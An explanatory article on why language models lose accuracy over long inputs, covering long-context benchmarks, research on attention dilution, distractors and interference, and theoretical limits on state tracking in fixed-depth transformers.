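*RULER*, which Hsieh, Sun and colleagues at Nvidia published in 2024, combines 13 tasks. Some hide several needles instead of one. Others ask for the most frequent words in the text or for all the variables that hold a certain value. In the variable task, the text might contain "X1 = 12345" on one page, "X2 = X1" much later and "X3 = X2" after that, so finding that X3 holds 12345 requires following the chain.

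The researchers called a length effective if a model scored at least 85.6% at that length, which is what the small Llama 2 7B model scored on texts of 4,000 tokens. All 17 models they tested claimed a window of at least 32,000 tokens, but only about half met this standard at 32,000. The results are from 2024 and developers have since replaced these models, but the method is still useful because it turns "effective context length" into a number.

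*NoLiMa* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) removes the words shared by the question and the relevant sentence. In one example, the question asks which character has been to Helsinki, and the relevant sentence says that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum. The model has to know that Kiasma is in Helsinki to connect the two. At 32,000 tokens, 10 of the 12 models fell below half of their accuracy on short texts. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from about 99% to about 70%. NoLiMa defines a model's effective length as the longest at which it keeps at least 85% of its accuracy on short texts. For GPT-4o, this was about 8,000 tokens, a sixteenth of its window.

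The two definitions can give different results for the same model. A model that scores 60% on short texts and 55% at 100,000 tokens has no effective length by RULER's standard, because it never reaches 85.6%. It is still effective at 100,000 tokens by NoLiMa's standard, however, because it keeps 92% of its short-text accuracy. An effective length is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the task and the threshold.

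Chroma points out that 72.4% of NoLiMa's pairs require outside knowledge to make the connection, so a model can answer wrongly because its search failed or because it didn't know the fact.

### Chroma's tests of 18 models

In July 2025, Chroma tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, the Claude 4 models, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3. Its report popularised the term "context rot" for the fall in accuracy as the token history grows. Most earlier tests made the task harder as the text grew, but Chroma kept the question and answer fixed and changed only the amount of surrounding text, testing each combination of needle and haystack at eight lengths. The needle experiments took 194,480 model calls.

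The haystacks were essays by the investor Paul Graham or research papers. For each topic, Chroma wrote eight needles that answered the same question, with wording that ranged from close to the question's to distant from it. It measured closeness by averaging the results of five embedding models, which turn sentences into vectors so that a program can compare their meaning. On short texts, the better systems found even the needles with distant wording, so the questions themselves were not too hard. As the text grew, accuracy on those needles fell faster than on the close ones.

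Chroma then added distractors, sentences that resemble the needle but do not answer the question. One question asked for the best writing advice that the narrator got from a college classmate, and the needle recommended writing every week. The four distractors described:

- advice from a professor
- the classmate's worst advice
- advice from a high school classmate
- advice that the narrator no longer believed in

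Even one distractor lowered accuracy, and all four lowered it further. Some distractors lowered it more than others, and these differences grew as the input got longer. Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 often responded that they could not find an answer, while the GPT models were the most likely to give a confident wrong answer.

The effect of the surrounding text was harder to interpret. When the haystack was essays, models found needles about research papers more easily than needles about writing, which suggests that a needle stands out when its subject is different. When the haystack was research papers, the needle's subject made almost no difference. Chroma considers two topics too few for a general conclusion. All 18 models did better when the researchers shuffled the haystack's sentences into random order. This is surprising because an unrelated sentence would seem to stand out more in a coherent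 essay, and Chroma offers no explanation.

The study also tested a more realistic task, answering questions about long chat histories from the LongMemEval benchmark. Chroma compared two versions of 306 prompts. The full version averaged about 113,000 tokens, and the focused version contained only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did better on the focused version. One question was how many days passed between a gardening workshop and the planting of tomato saplings. Given the full history, Claude Sonnet 4 answered that the dates were missing, although they were there. Letting models reason before answering improved scores on both versions but did not close the gap.

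In the last experiment, models had to copy a list of 25 to 10,000 words. All the words were the same except one, for example "apples" in a long row of "apple". The score measured how many single-character changes would turn the copy into the original. Accuracy fell with length in every model. Some kept repeating the word until they hit their output limit, and Qwen3-8B stopped partway through copying 5,000 words and wrote that it needed to "chill out" and perhaps go to the beach. The output grows with the input, so the test measures how well a model writes a long text as well as how well it reads one.

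Chroma's products select relevant text for a model, so the company benefits when people believe that long prompts work badly. But it published its code, and its results point in the same direction as those of RULER and NoLiMa. The Qwen results need more caution because Chroma had stretched those models to four times their original window, which may have caused part of the decline. All 18 models are now more than a year old, so the study is also weak evidence of how much accuracy a current model would lose.

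### Tasks that need the whole history

A search needs only a few sentences of a long text, but *Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) tests models on tasks that need all of it. To count the spam messages in a list of 3,000, for example, a model must judge each message and add up the results. Part of the benchmark uses lists of short texts like this, and in another part the model must work out statistics about the transcripts of a long role-playing game. At 128,000 tokens, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all scored below 50% on both parts. These were among the strongest models of 2025, and several of them were nearly perfect at finding a single planted sentence in a text of that length.

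In GraphWalks, a test from OpenAI, the prompt describes a network of points joined by arrows, with a random code as each point's name. In one version, the model has to find the points it can reach from a given point in a certain number of steps, using each result to look up the next. In an easier version, called Parents, it only has to find every point with an arrow to a given one. Chroma notes that a longer prompt also means a larger network, so a lower score may come from the harder problem as much as from the longer text.

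Two other tests separate these causes better. In Latent List, the model tracks a fixed number of changes to a list in a computer program, and other code fills the rest of the prompt. Filler operations that cancel each other out reduce accuracy more than print statements do, so the kind of filler matters as well as its length. In AbsenceBench, the model must identify which part of a text is missing from a copy. According to Chroma, scores fall as the text grows, although the task looks about as easy as a needle search. Attention finds information by matching keys, and there is no key to match for a deleted sentence.

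### Scores of recent models

MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution) is a common test for current models. The history is a long conversation in which the user makes nearly identical requests, for instance eight requests for a poem about rain, with many other requests in between. The model has to reproduce a particular reply, such as the third poem. Searching for "poem about rain" finds eight candidates, so the model also has to keep track of their order. The score measures how closely the model's text matches the right reply.

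OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the results for that model and its predecessor. Agentpedia, a blog, takes its GraphWalks results for two Claude models from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). The GraphWalks scores are for the version with several steps, and they fall when the model misses a point or names a wrong one.

| Model | Test | Score at shorter length | Score at longer length |
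|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | MRCR, eight similar requests | 91.5 (256,000–512,000 tokens) | 73.8 (512,000–1 million) |
| GPT-6 Astra | MRCR, eight similar requests | 100.0 (256,000–512,000 tokens) | 96.3 (512,000–1 million) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | GraphWalks | 85.9 (256,000 tokens) | 68.1 (1 million) |
| Claude Mythos 5 | GraphWalks | 91.1 (256,000 tokens) | 79.4 (1 million) |

GPT-6 Astra has almost solved MRCR with eight requests, so later models such as GPT-6.2 Astra would need a harder test to show an improvement. OpenAI's table has no MRCR scores for Claude or Gemini.

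Claude Mythos 5's scores on GraphWalks still decline, but by fewer points than Opus 4.8's. At a million tokens, Mythos 5 scored 97.5 on Parents, 18 points more than on the multi-step version. It can evidently read a network of that size with few mistakes, and more of the difficulty lies in chaining the lookups. The results should also apply to Claude Fable 5, because Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model with different safeguards.

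With a threshold of 90 points, GPT-6 Astra's effective length on MRCR is close to its full window, while GPT-5.6 Sol's is above 512,000 tokens but short of the full window. On GraphWalks, the effective length is between 256,000 and a million tokens for Mythos 5 and below 256,000 for Opus 4.8. All four models accept about a million tokens.

*DeepSeek-V4* compares several models at a million tokens under the same settings, though with earlier versions of Claude and Gemini. It uses MRCR and CorpusQA, which asks questions about a large collection of documents and which DeepSeek considers closer to real use:

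| Model | MRCR | CorpusQA |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.9 | 71.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 83.5 | 62.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.7 | 60.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.3 | 53.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, no reasoning | 44.7 | 35.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, no reasoning | 37.5 | 15.5 |

Every model scored 9 to 23 points lower on CorpusQA than on MRCR, although the two scores measure different things. On MRCR, the DeepSeek models' scores were highly stable up to 128,000 tokens and declined beyond that. The MRCR figures are not directly comparable with OpenAI's, because the two companies may have used different numbers of requests and different lengths.

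The last two rows show the same DeepSeek models answering without writing out any reasoning. This nearly halved the Pro model's MRCR score and cut Flash's CorpusQA score to a quarter of what it was with reasoning. The weights and the million tokens of input were the same, so a model's effective length also depends on how much it may write before it answers. Most of the benefit came from moderate reasoning. DeepSeek's "High" setting brought the Pro model to 83.3 on MRCR, and the higher "Max" setting added only 0.2 points. On CorpusQA, which requires combining more of the text, Max added 5.5 points over High.

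## Why accuracy falls as the history grows

Researchers have proposed three explanations for why models lose accuracy on long histories. Suppose a model has to find a flight's departure gate in a long email thread, and only one email gives it.

The first explanation is length itself, meaning that any added text, even blank lines, makes the model less accurate. The second is competition for attention, in which added text that resembles the email the model needs, such as text that gives the gates of other flights, draws attention weight away from that email. The third is interference, in which attention reaches the right email but the model mixes its content with that of the other emails when it forms the answer.

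| Explanation | Effect of harmless filler | Attention when the model errs | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | accuracy falls | possibly on the right text | a shorter history |
| Competition | little change | on rival text | fewer rivals, or sharper attention |
| Interference | little change | mostly on the right text | weakening the content of other items |

More than one of them can be true, and the answer may differ between looking up a fact and reasoning about it.

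### The share of attention left on the evidence

Call the text that the model needs the evidence. If the evidence is a single token with the score s*, and the other tokens have the scores s_j, softmax gives the evidence the share

a* = e^s* / (e^s* + Σ e^s_j)

Suppose the evidence scores 14 points higher than each of 32,000 neutral tokens. Each neutral token then has e^−14 times the weight of the evidence, or about 1/1,200,000. Together their weights add up to 0.027 times that of the evidence, so the evidence gets 1/1.027, or 97%, of the attention. A single rival that scores as high as the evidence adds 1 to the denominator, which cuts that share to just under 50%.

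A margin of 14 is larger than those *The First Drop of Ink* (Gao, Chen and Huang, 2026) measured in the retrieval heads of an 8-billion-weight Llama model. The passage with the answer scored 7 to 10 points above a repeated filler sentence ("The grass is green") but only 2 to 3 points above hard distractors, which were Wikipedia passages on the same topic that did not contain the answer.

Evidence usually spans more than one token, which increases its total share of attention. Suppose an answer passage of 100 tokens sits among 32,000 others, with a margin of 7 over filler and 2.5 over hard distractors. The passage gets 77% of the attention if all the other text is filler, 26% if a tenth of it is hard distractors, and 4% if all of it is hard distractors. Most of the drop therefore comes from the first tenth. Gao and colleagues found a similar pattern for accuracy. At 128,000 tokens, replacing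 the first 10% of the filler with hard distractors caused 58% of one model's total drop in accuracy on a set of search questions.

### Why softmax spreads out

*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos et al., 2024) proves that attention must eventually spread out as the input grows. If the highest and lowest scores in a head differ by at most δ, each of n tokens has a weight between e^−δ/n and e^δ/n. Both bounds shrink towards zero as n grows, so no token can keep a fixed share of the attention. In a trained transformer, the same δ holds for inputs of any length, because the vocabulary is finite and the parameters are fixed.

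They also trained a small model with one attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. Its attention was sharp on sets of that size but became more evenly spread as they kept doubling the size.

The theorem does not give a length at which this becomes a problem, because that length depends on the spread δ. When Veličković and colleagues ran Gemma 2B, a small Google model, on about 4,000 tokens of program code, the spread averaged 5.7 across heads and reached 14.8 in the sharpest one. With a spread of 5.7, one token can take at most 7% of the attention among 4,000 tokens and 0.03% among a million. With a spread of 14.8, one token could still take more than 70% among a million. Heads that separate tokens well can therefore stay sharp at any length current models accept.

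*Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues, 2026) derives how far the evidence's score must be above the average distractor's as the number of distractors grows. The derivation assumes that distractor scores are independent random draws from a normal distribution and that the evidence's score has a fixed ceiling. The highest of N draws is roughly √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the mean, so the required margin grows slowly, from about 3.7 standard deviations for 1,000 distractors to 5.3 for a million. Because the evidence's score is capped, adding distractors makes it likelier that one of them beats it. N counts only text that could plausibly match the query, so a million tokens of unrelated text may contain few effective distractors. Real scores are not independent, and a model has many heads, so the result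 describes one way to fail and does not predict a particular model's accuracy.

### Attention sinks

A head's attention weights must sum to 1 even when no earlier token is useful to it. Many heads then put most of their weight on the first token of the text, which researchers call an attention sink. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) introduced the term and found that in most layers the first token received more than half of the attention from a position 4,096 tokens into the text. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) found that almost 80% of attention went to the first token on a typical prompt in Llama 3.1 405B.

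This attention changes little because the first token's value vector is small. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the start of the text. The sink lets the head do almost nothing when there is no apostrophe. According to *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024), the first token's key acts like a constant bias. The extra term that DeepSeek-V4 adds to its softmax denominator has a similar effect without using up a token.

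Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks also stop information from mixing too much across many layers. They changed "greatest" to "best" in a prompt for Gemma 7B and tracked how far the change spread to other positions. It spread much further when they removed the marker at the start of the text.

Attention sinks make a small share of attention on the evidence harder to interpret. A head may put 80% of its weight on the first token because it has nothing to retrieve, while another head retrieves the evidence. The share of attention on the evidence is therefore informative only in heads that retrieve something.

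### The masked-filler test

The main evidence that length itself lowers accuracy comes from Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They inserted filler between the evidence and the question in short problems. In one example, the evidence is that x1 is 100 and x2 equals x1, and the question is what x2 + 46 equals. With 25,000 spaces between them, the model wrote that x2 equals 100, but three steps later it wrote that it did not have the value of x2.

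In one study, researchers first lengthened the input with essays and tested whether models could still find the evidence by asking them to recite it exactly. With 30,000 tokens of input, Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 problems from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, without error. It recited just as many from the short versions, but its accuracy in answering the problems was 24.2% lower with the long input.

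Essays could still distract the model, so Du and colleagues then masked the filler. Every filler token got an attention weight of zero, but the positions kept counting through it. The model could attend only to the evidence and the question, exactly as in the short problem, except that the two were further apart. This table shows accuracy in percent without filler and with 30,000 masked tokens:

| Task | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
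|---|---|---|
| Adding three of 50 listed variables | 97.0 → 47.0 | 66.0 → 32.0 |
| Maths word problems | 86.1 → 66.5 | 64.5 → 49.4 |
| MMLU | 62.8 → 41.7 | 53.8 → 42.0 |
| Python functions | 57.3 → 7.3 | 34.8 → 26.9 |

Du and colleagues conclude that length alone lowers accuracy, even without distracting text. They suspect that models are biased towards the positions they saw most in training. They could not use masking on commercial models, so they tested three of them with blank space instead. After 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 still added the variables perfectly, and GPT-4o lost 7 points on the maths problems. Claude lost 67.6 points on MMLU, by far the largest drop.

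Rotary position embedding is one possible cause. The slowest pair of numbers in a 128-entry key turns by only about 0.007 degrees from one token to the next. *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* (2026) shows that such slow pairs change the attention score too little to distinguish neighbouring positions, which can hurt tasks that need the item just before or after a target. The fast pairs distinguish neighbours, but their angles repeat every few tokens.

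### Neutral filler against competing statements

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, argues that the masked-filler test does not measure length. Liu's own test hides the sentence "The secret code of the river is 4821." at a random place in a text and asks for the river's code. The length stays the same while the surrounding text varies:

- **Neutral:** random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence.
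- **Competing:** sentences of the same form, each giving a code for one of 51 nouns.
- **Masked:** neutral text that the model cannot attend to, with the positions preserved.

Liu ran this experiment on five open-weight models with 0.5 to 3 billion weights. Liu tested Qwen2.5-1.5B on the longest texts, from about 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, and its accuracy was 0.96 to 1.00 with neutral text and 0.11 to 0.21 with competing statements. Three of the other models also lost almost no accuracy with neutral text at up to 4,000 tokens, while OLMo-2-1B fell to 0.91 at 2,048 tokens.

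Liu also measured the loss, which is the natural logarithm of how many times less likely the correct code became than with no surrounding text. These are the medians for Qwen2.5-1.5B at 32,000 tokens:

| Surrounding text | Loss in nats | Probability of the correct code, compared with no surrounding text |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral numbers | 0.004 | 99.6% |
| The same numbers, masked | 1.20 | 30% |
| Competing statements | 4.76 | 0.9% |

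These losses tended to grow as the share of attention on the evidence fell. For each model, Liu picked the eight heads that attended most strongly to the evidence in the short text. In every trial, he measured the share of these heads' attention that went from the last token of the question to the evidence. Over 126,473 trials, log(1/a*), where a* is this share, explained 35% to 58% of the variance in the loss, depending on the model, and the logarithm of the text's length explained 2% to 8%. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the loss stayed near zero until the share fell to about 0.35, then rose steeply.

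### Rival values for the same key

Most of the increase in loss came from sentences that gave the river a different code. In texts of up to 2,048 tokens, the average loss was between 0.02 and 0.34 nats without such a sentence and between 1.38 and 3.24 nats with at least one. Sentences that gave codes to other nouns had little effect.

But when a text gives the river two codes, even a perfect reader could only guess which is correct, because the evidence has the same wording as its rivals and appears at a random place. The 32,000-token texts contained about 50 rival codes on average. Guessing evenly among 51 codes would produce a loss of about 3.9 nats, and the model's loss was 4.76. Much of the fall in accuracy at that length is therefore unavoidable, though the model did do worse than an even guess. At 2,048 tokens, a single rival led to a loss of 1.37 nats, while a coin flip between two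 codes would give 0.69.

Among texts without a rival code, Liu found that the attention share explained only 2% to 10% of the variance in the loss, so the strong overall relationship mostly reflects the difference between consistent and contradictory texts. Liu did not intervene on attention, so the data can't establish that a lower share causes the errors. All the retrieval results come from one artificial task. Every text of 4,096 tokens or more contained at least one contradiction, so the effect of merely similar sentences at those lengths remains unmeasured.

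Questions with a defined answer give cleaner evidence. In *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading*, Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026) gave two small models one passage with the answer and 19 others, none of which contained it. The first version used the 19 passages that a search engine ranked highest for the question. The second kept four of those and replaced 15 with low-ranked passages of the same length. The percentage of exactly correct answers was:

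| Model | Answer passage only | 19 high-ranked distractors | 4 high-ranked, 15 low-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 52.5 | 24.5 | 30.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 51.5 | 22.0 | 26.5 |

The last two columns had the same number of passages, so weaker competition explains the improvement, although Qwen's gain in exact answers could have been due to chance. Most of the loss remained, but this doesn't show that length caused it, because four strong distractors were still present and Gao and colleagues found that a few distractors cause most of the harm.

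Gao and colleagues have the best evidence that unrelated text also lowers accuracy. They started with 131,000 tokens, 20% hard distractors and 80% random Wikipedia passages, and removed only random passages. Accuracy rose steadily as the total shrank to 47,000 tokens, even though the hard distractors stayed at about 26,000. Removing hard distractors from a text with 80% hard distractors and 20% random passages helped about as much. If random passages had as little weight as the repeated filler sentence, removing them should have made almost no difference. Either length itself has an effect, or ordinary passages compete more than the filler does. Gao and colleagues did not report a margin for random passages, which would settle the question.

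### The objection to masking

Liu repeated the masked-filler test on MMLU with two models. Accuracy fell by 11 to 18 points with 30,000 masked tokens, similar to the result of Du and colleagues. But masking also lowered accuracy in the retrieval task, where visible filler had done no harm. At 32,000 tokens, accuracy with the three kinds of neutral text was 0.96 to 0.99 when the text was visible and 0.48 to 0.54 when it was masked.

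Masking text leaves a gap of thousands of empty positions, which a model never encounters in training. Liu therefore attributes the loss to this gap and recommends that any claim about length be backed by the same test with visible neutral text. The argument is convincing for retrieval, where the visible text took up exactly the same positions.

It is less convincing for reasoning. Liu compared visible and masked filler on MMLU only at up to 4,096 tokens, with Qwen2.5-1.5B:

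| Filler | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 59.1% |
| Visible neutral text | 57.5% |
| Masked neutral text | 53.9% |
| Blank space | 36.0% |

Neutral text did little harm here, but blank space lowered accuracy by 23 points. When Du and colleagues put 3,750 tokens of essays before the question, Mistral's accuracy on maths problems fell from 70.6% to 49.3%, and with 26,250 tokens it fell to 35.5%. Liu's objection does not affect this result, because the essays were visible, ordinary text, although they may distract a model more than random numbers do.

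### Finding an item and still getting it wrong

The N-back task tests interference. A person sees a series of letters and says for each one whether it matches the letter N places earlier. In a 2-back task with the letters r, t, k, r, the last letter does not match, because the letter two places earlier is t. The first r is a lure, a matching letter at the wrong distance. People get worse as N grows, and lures cause most of their false alarms.

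Language models show the same pattern even though all the letters remain in their history. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like Working Memory Interference in Large Language Models*, found that a two-layer transformer can learn the task perfectly, but various pretrained models struggle with it. They propose that these models hold several items in overlapping representations and have to suppress the irrelevant ones.

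The alternative explanation is that attention cannot separate neighbouring positions and selects the wrong letter. *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (Gong, 2026) compared the two explanations in 15 models with 70 million to 14 billion weights. Each test sequence had only 24 letters, so a long history could not be the problem. At N = 2, the typical model wrongly reported a match for 79% of lures one place away from the target, but for only 4% of other non-matching letters.

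Gong identified the heads that mattered most for the task by copying one head's output at a time between two sequences with different answers. When the models missed a match, the top five heads still attended to the target in all but 16%, 7% and 8% of cases for N = 2, 3 and 4. In some misses, the output of these heads already pointed to the wrong answer, while in others it pointed to the right one but later layers did not preserve it.

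With lures, by contrast, a line next to the target, usually the lure's, received more attention than the target on 91% to 96% of false alarms. These heads attend to the matching letter wherever it appears. The model then has to compute that the distance is wrong, and it does. At N = 2, a simple classifier reading the model's activations distinguished matches from lures almost perfectly, but the model's own answers barely separated them.

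Gong then changed the models' internal computation and measured sensitivity, written d′, which is 0 for guessing and higher when a model separates matches from non-matches better. The models' median was 2.57 at N = 1 and 0.91 at N = 4. The table shows the median change over N = 2 to 4:

| Intervention | Change in d′ |
|---|---|
| Sharpen the attention of the three main heads | +0.05 |
| Halve the letter information of every earlier item except the target | +0.60 |
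| Remove random information of the same size | −0.03 |
| Remove the target's letter instead | −1.54 |

Halving the distractors' letter information helped in 42 of 43 combinations of model and N, and it helped more in larger models. In Qwen2.5-14B at N = 3, it raised d′ from 1.60 to 3.38. When Gao and colleagues sharpened the attention of a Llama model during question answering, its accuracy fell, probably because its weights had adapted to ordinary softmax in training.

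These results support interference over imprecise attention as the explanation, at least for missed matches. But the main intervention is less specific than it looks. It requires knowing the target in advance, so it effectively marks the right letter for the model. It also weakens the letters in the residual stream. The model computes both keys and values from that stream, so the intervention probably reduces attention to lures as well as interference in the values the model reads. The study covers one letter task and models of up to 14 billion weights.

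Gong compares the result with theories of human working memory in which items remain available but compete when people use them. Researchers cannot tell from behaviour alone whether a person retrieved the wrong item or misused the right one, but in a model they can observe both steps.

### Old values that get in the way

Interference also occurs when a text updates the same fact several times. For example, a patient's file might list twelve blood pressure readings when the question asks only for the latest. Unlike in the example of the river's codes, this question has a correct answer. *Unable to Forget* (2025) tested models with 0.6 billion to more than 600 billion weights and found that accuracy fell in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of interference, without levelling off. Going from 2 old values to 4 therefore lowers accuracy about as much as going from 20 to 40. The decline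 did not depend on the total length of the input.

Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *Transformers Remember First, Forget Last*, gave 39 models conflicting information and found that all of them remembered early values better than recent ones. They note that human memory usually shows the opposite pattern. But Xiong and colleagues found a bias towards recent items in the N-back task, so the direction of the error seems to depend on the task.

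### Looking up a fact and reasoning about it

The evidence suggests that accuracy in looking up a fact falls mainly because the history contains similar text. Small models can ignore thousands of neutral tokens, but passages on the same topic or older values of the same fact cause large losses. Training can reduce the problem considerably. GPT-6 Astra, for example, has almost solved MRCR, a test that consists almost entirely of picking the right passage from among similar ones.

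Reasoning seems to suffer from unrelated text as well. Hankache and colleagues placed ordinary chats before science questions. The chats contained no competing answers, yet every model lost accuracy, mostly within the first 16,000 tokens. They suggest that a little extra text is enough to change answers the model was unsure of, while confident answers stay the same through much longer histories. If length alone caused the loss, we would expect accuracy to fall more steadily.

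Small errors also matter more in multi-step reasoning because, as Ghaffari and colleagues point out, interference can occur each time the model has to select evidence. A model that picks the right information 98% of the time gets through ten such steps without an error only 82% of the time, so a loss too small to notice in a lookup test can be obvious in a maths problem.

The same remedy fits all three explanations. Du and colleagues had a model first copy out the relevant text, then solve the problem from that copy alone. With 26,250 tokens of essays in the history, this raised Mistral's accuracy on maths problems from 35.5% to 66.7%. The new prompt is shorter and also contains less competing text, so we can't tell from the improvement which of the two had caused the errors. The model also cannot use anything it failed to copy in the first step.

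## Tracking a state that changes

State tracking is working out the current value of something that successive events have changed. That value may appear nowhere in the token history. Suppose a series of emails reschedules a meeting. If each email gives the new time, such as "the meeting is now at 4 p.m.", a model only has to look up the latest email. If the emails give only changes, such as "an hour later than planned" and "half an hour earlier", none of them contains the current time, and the model has to combine them all.

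Mozer and colleagues contrast state tracking with the latch problem, a test from the 1990s in which a network must use one piece of information it read much earlier in a sequence. The latch problem was hard for the recurrent networks of the time but is easy for a transformer, which can attend directly to the earlier token. State tracking can favour recurrent networks because they update their hidden state with each new event.

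### Four swaps of three cups

Three cups stand in a row in the order ABC. Someone swaps the cups in two positions, four times in a row. The obvious method is to follow the cups:

| Positions swapped | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | BAC |
| 2 and 3 | BCA |
| 1 and 2 | CBA |
| 1 and 3 | ABC |

Each row depends on the one above it, so the steps have to happen one after another. A computation's serial depth is the length of its longest chain of such steps, which is four here.

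A computer can also combine the swaps before applying them to any cups. Swapping positions 1 and 2 and then 2 and 3 moves the first cup to the end of the row. Swapping 1 and 2 and then 1 and 3 moves the last cup to the front. Neither pair depends on the other, so the computer can work out both at once. In a second round, it combines the two results. Moving the first cup to the end and then the last cup to the front changes nothing, so the final order is ABC.

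This takes two rounds instead of four steps. Each round doubles the number of swaps that one result covers, so 100 swaps take seven rounds instead of 100 steps. The method works because regrouping the swaps doesn't change the outcome, although reordering them can. If the first two swaps had come in the opposite order, the row after them would have been CAB instead of BCA.

With only three cups, an even shorter method works, a version of one that Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) describe in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* It assigns 0 to the swap of positions 2 and 3, 1 to the swap of 1 and 2, and 2 to the swap of 1 and 3, then alternately adds and subtracts these numbers, working backwards from the last swap. Here that gives 2 − 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. After an even number of swaps, the remainder when this total is divided by 3 is the number of places each cup has moved to the right, with cups that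 leave the right end of the row re-entering on the left. Here the remainder is 0, so the order is ABC again. After an odd number of swaps, the result is the same as making only the swap whose number equals the remainder.

Attention suits this kind of sum because a head can gather numbers from every position at once, so the number of layers doesn't have to grow with the number of swaps. For five cups, nobody knows a method like this, and there is a theoretical reason to think none exists.

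### Why one pass through the layers has a limit

The argument concerns a single pass, in which the model processes its token history once and produces the next token. It has four premises:

1. A transformer has the same number of layers however long its input is.
2. A circuit in the class TC0 can reproduce one pass of a transformer.
3. Composing rearrangements of five objects is among the hardest problems in a class called NC1.
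4. TC0 does not contain all of NC1.

A longer input gives each layer more positions to work on but adds no layers. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes the computation as getting wider but never deeper. The number of layers therefore limits the serial depth of a pass.

A circuit is a network of simple gates that compute with zeros and ones, and its depth is the length of the longest path from input to output. TC0 is the class of problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve for inputs of any length, with the number of gates growing no faster than a fixed power of the input length. Each gate may read any number of inputs, and some gates take a majority vote, which lets the circuit count. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed in 2023 that such circuits can compute whatever a transformer computes in one pass, if the model's numbers have limited precision.

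In NC1, each gate reads only two inputs, but the circuit's depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length, so doubling the input adds only a fixed number of steps. Composing swaps in pairs is one such computation. NC1 also includes simulating any machine with a fixed number of states and working out whether a nested logical formula is true. David Barrington proved in 1986 that tracking permutations (rearrangements) of five objects is as hard as anything in NC1, because every other problem in the class can be turned into it. Researchers therefore use five objects as a test of state tracking in general.

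The claim that TC0 does not contain all of NC1 is a conjecture. Liu, Ash and colleagues called it a major open question in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022), and the hardness results that He and colleagues used in September 2026 still depended on an unproved assumption.

If all four premises hold, every transformer has a length beyond which it can't reliably compose permutations of five objects in one pass, however its developers train it. The argument does not give that length, and on its own it doesn't rule out that the model fails on only a few unusual inputs. He and colleagues therefore study the task's ceiling, their term for the best accuracy that any fixed-depth circuit can achieve on random inputs. They use the 60 permutations of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce. For long enough sequences of these, the ceiling is practically 1 in 60, the same as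 guessing.

### How far a given number of layers reaches

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, calculated how many layers are enough for an input of a particular length. Their result covers regular languages. A regular language is a set of strings that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise by reading one symbol at a time, so recognising one is a form of state tracking. They prove that a transformer with

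4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5

layers can do this for strings of up to n symbols, where the brackets mean rounding up. The construction composes the effects of neighbouring symbols in growing groups, like the pairs of swaps. It uses a simplified form of attention that divides the weight equally among the tokens with the highest score.

Merrill and Sabharwal estimate that a 32-layer model can handle strings of up to 107 symbols and an 80-layer model up to 440,000. These figures leave out the rounding in their formula, which lowers the guaranteed lengths to 64 and 262,144. Either way, the 48 extra layers raise the limit from the length of a sentence or two to that of several books.

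They then trained ordinary transformers on up to 1,024 permutations of five objects, using 100 million sequences. The models had 6 to 24 layers and had to give the running result at every position. The researchers measured how far into a sequence the best model of each depth stayed at least 95% accurate. The relationship between the number of layers d and this length n was close to

d = 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8

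By this formula, 6 layers can handle about 23 permutations, 12 layers about 55 and 24 layers about 310. Doubling the length takes about five more layers. The trained models handle longer sequences than the proof guarantees, which for 24 layers is only 16 symbols. The proof shows that a certain number of layers is enough, but a better solution may need fewer.

Making the vectors larger helped far less. In a 6-layer model, doubling their size added only about seven permutations to the length. A wider layer does more work in parallel, which doesn't help much when each step needs the result of the one before.

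He and colleagues trained smaller models on the same problem and found that two layers could track about 8 permutations, four layers about 30 and eight layers about 110. The longest inputs had 128 permutations, so the last figure could be an underestimate.

A similar proof covers the problem of deciding whether a path leads from one point to another in a network of points joined by arrows. For n points, 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers are enough, so a 32-layer transformer can handle 128 points. But the construction needs n³ blank tokens as working space. For 128 points that is about 2.1 million tokens, about twice the context window of most flagship models, so the proof is little help in judging what current models can do with such a network in one pass.

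### Shortcuts for simpler kinds of state

Many kinds of state are easier to track than five shuffled objects. Liu and colleagues prove that every machine with a finite number of states has a "shortcut", a solution that needs far fewer layers than there are events. Composing events in groups always works, and the number of layers it needs grows with the logarithm of the sequence length. For a large class of machines, a fixed number of layers is enough at any length.

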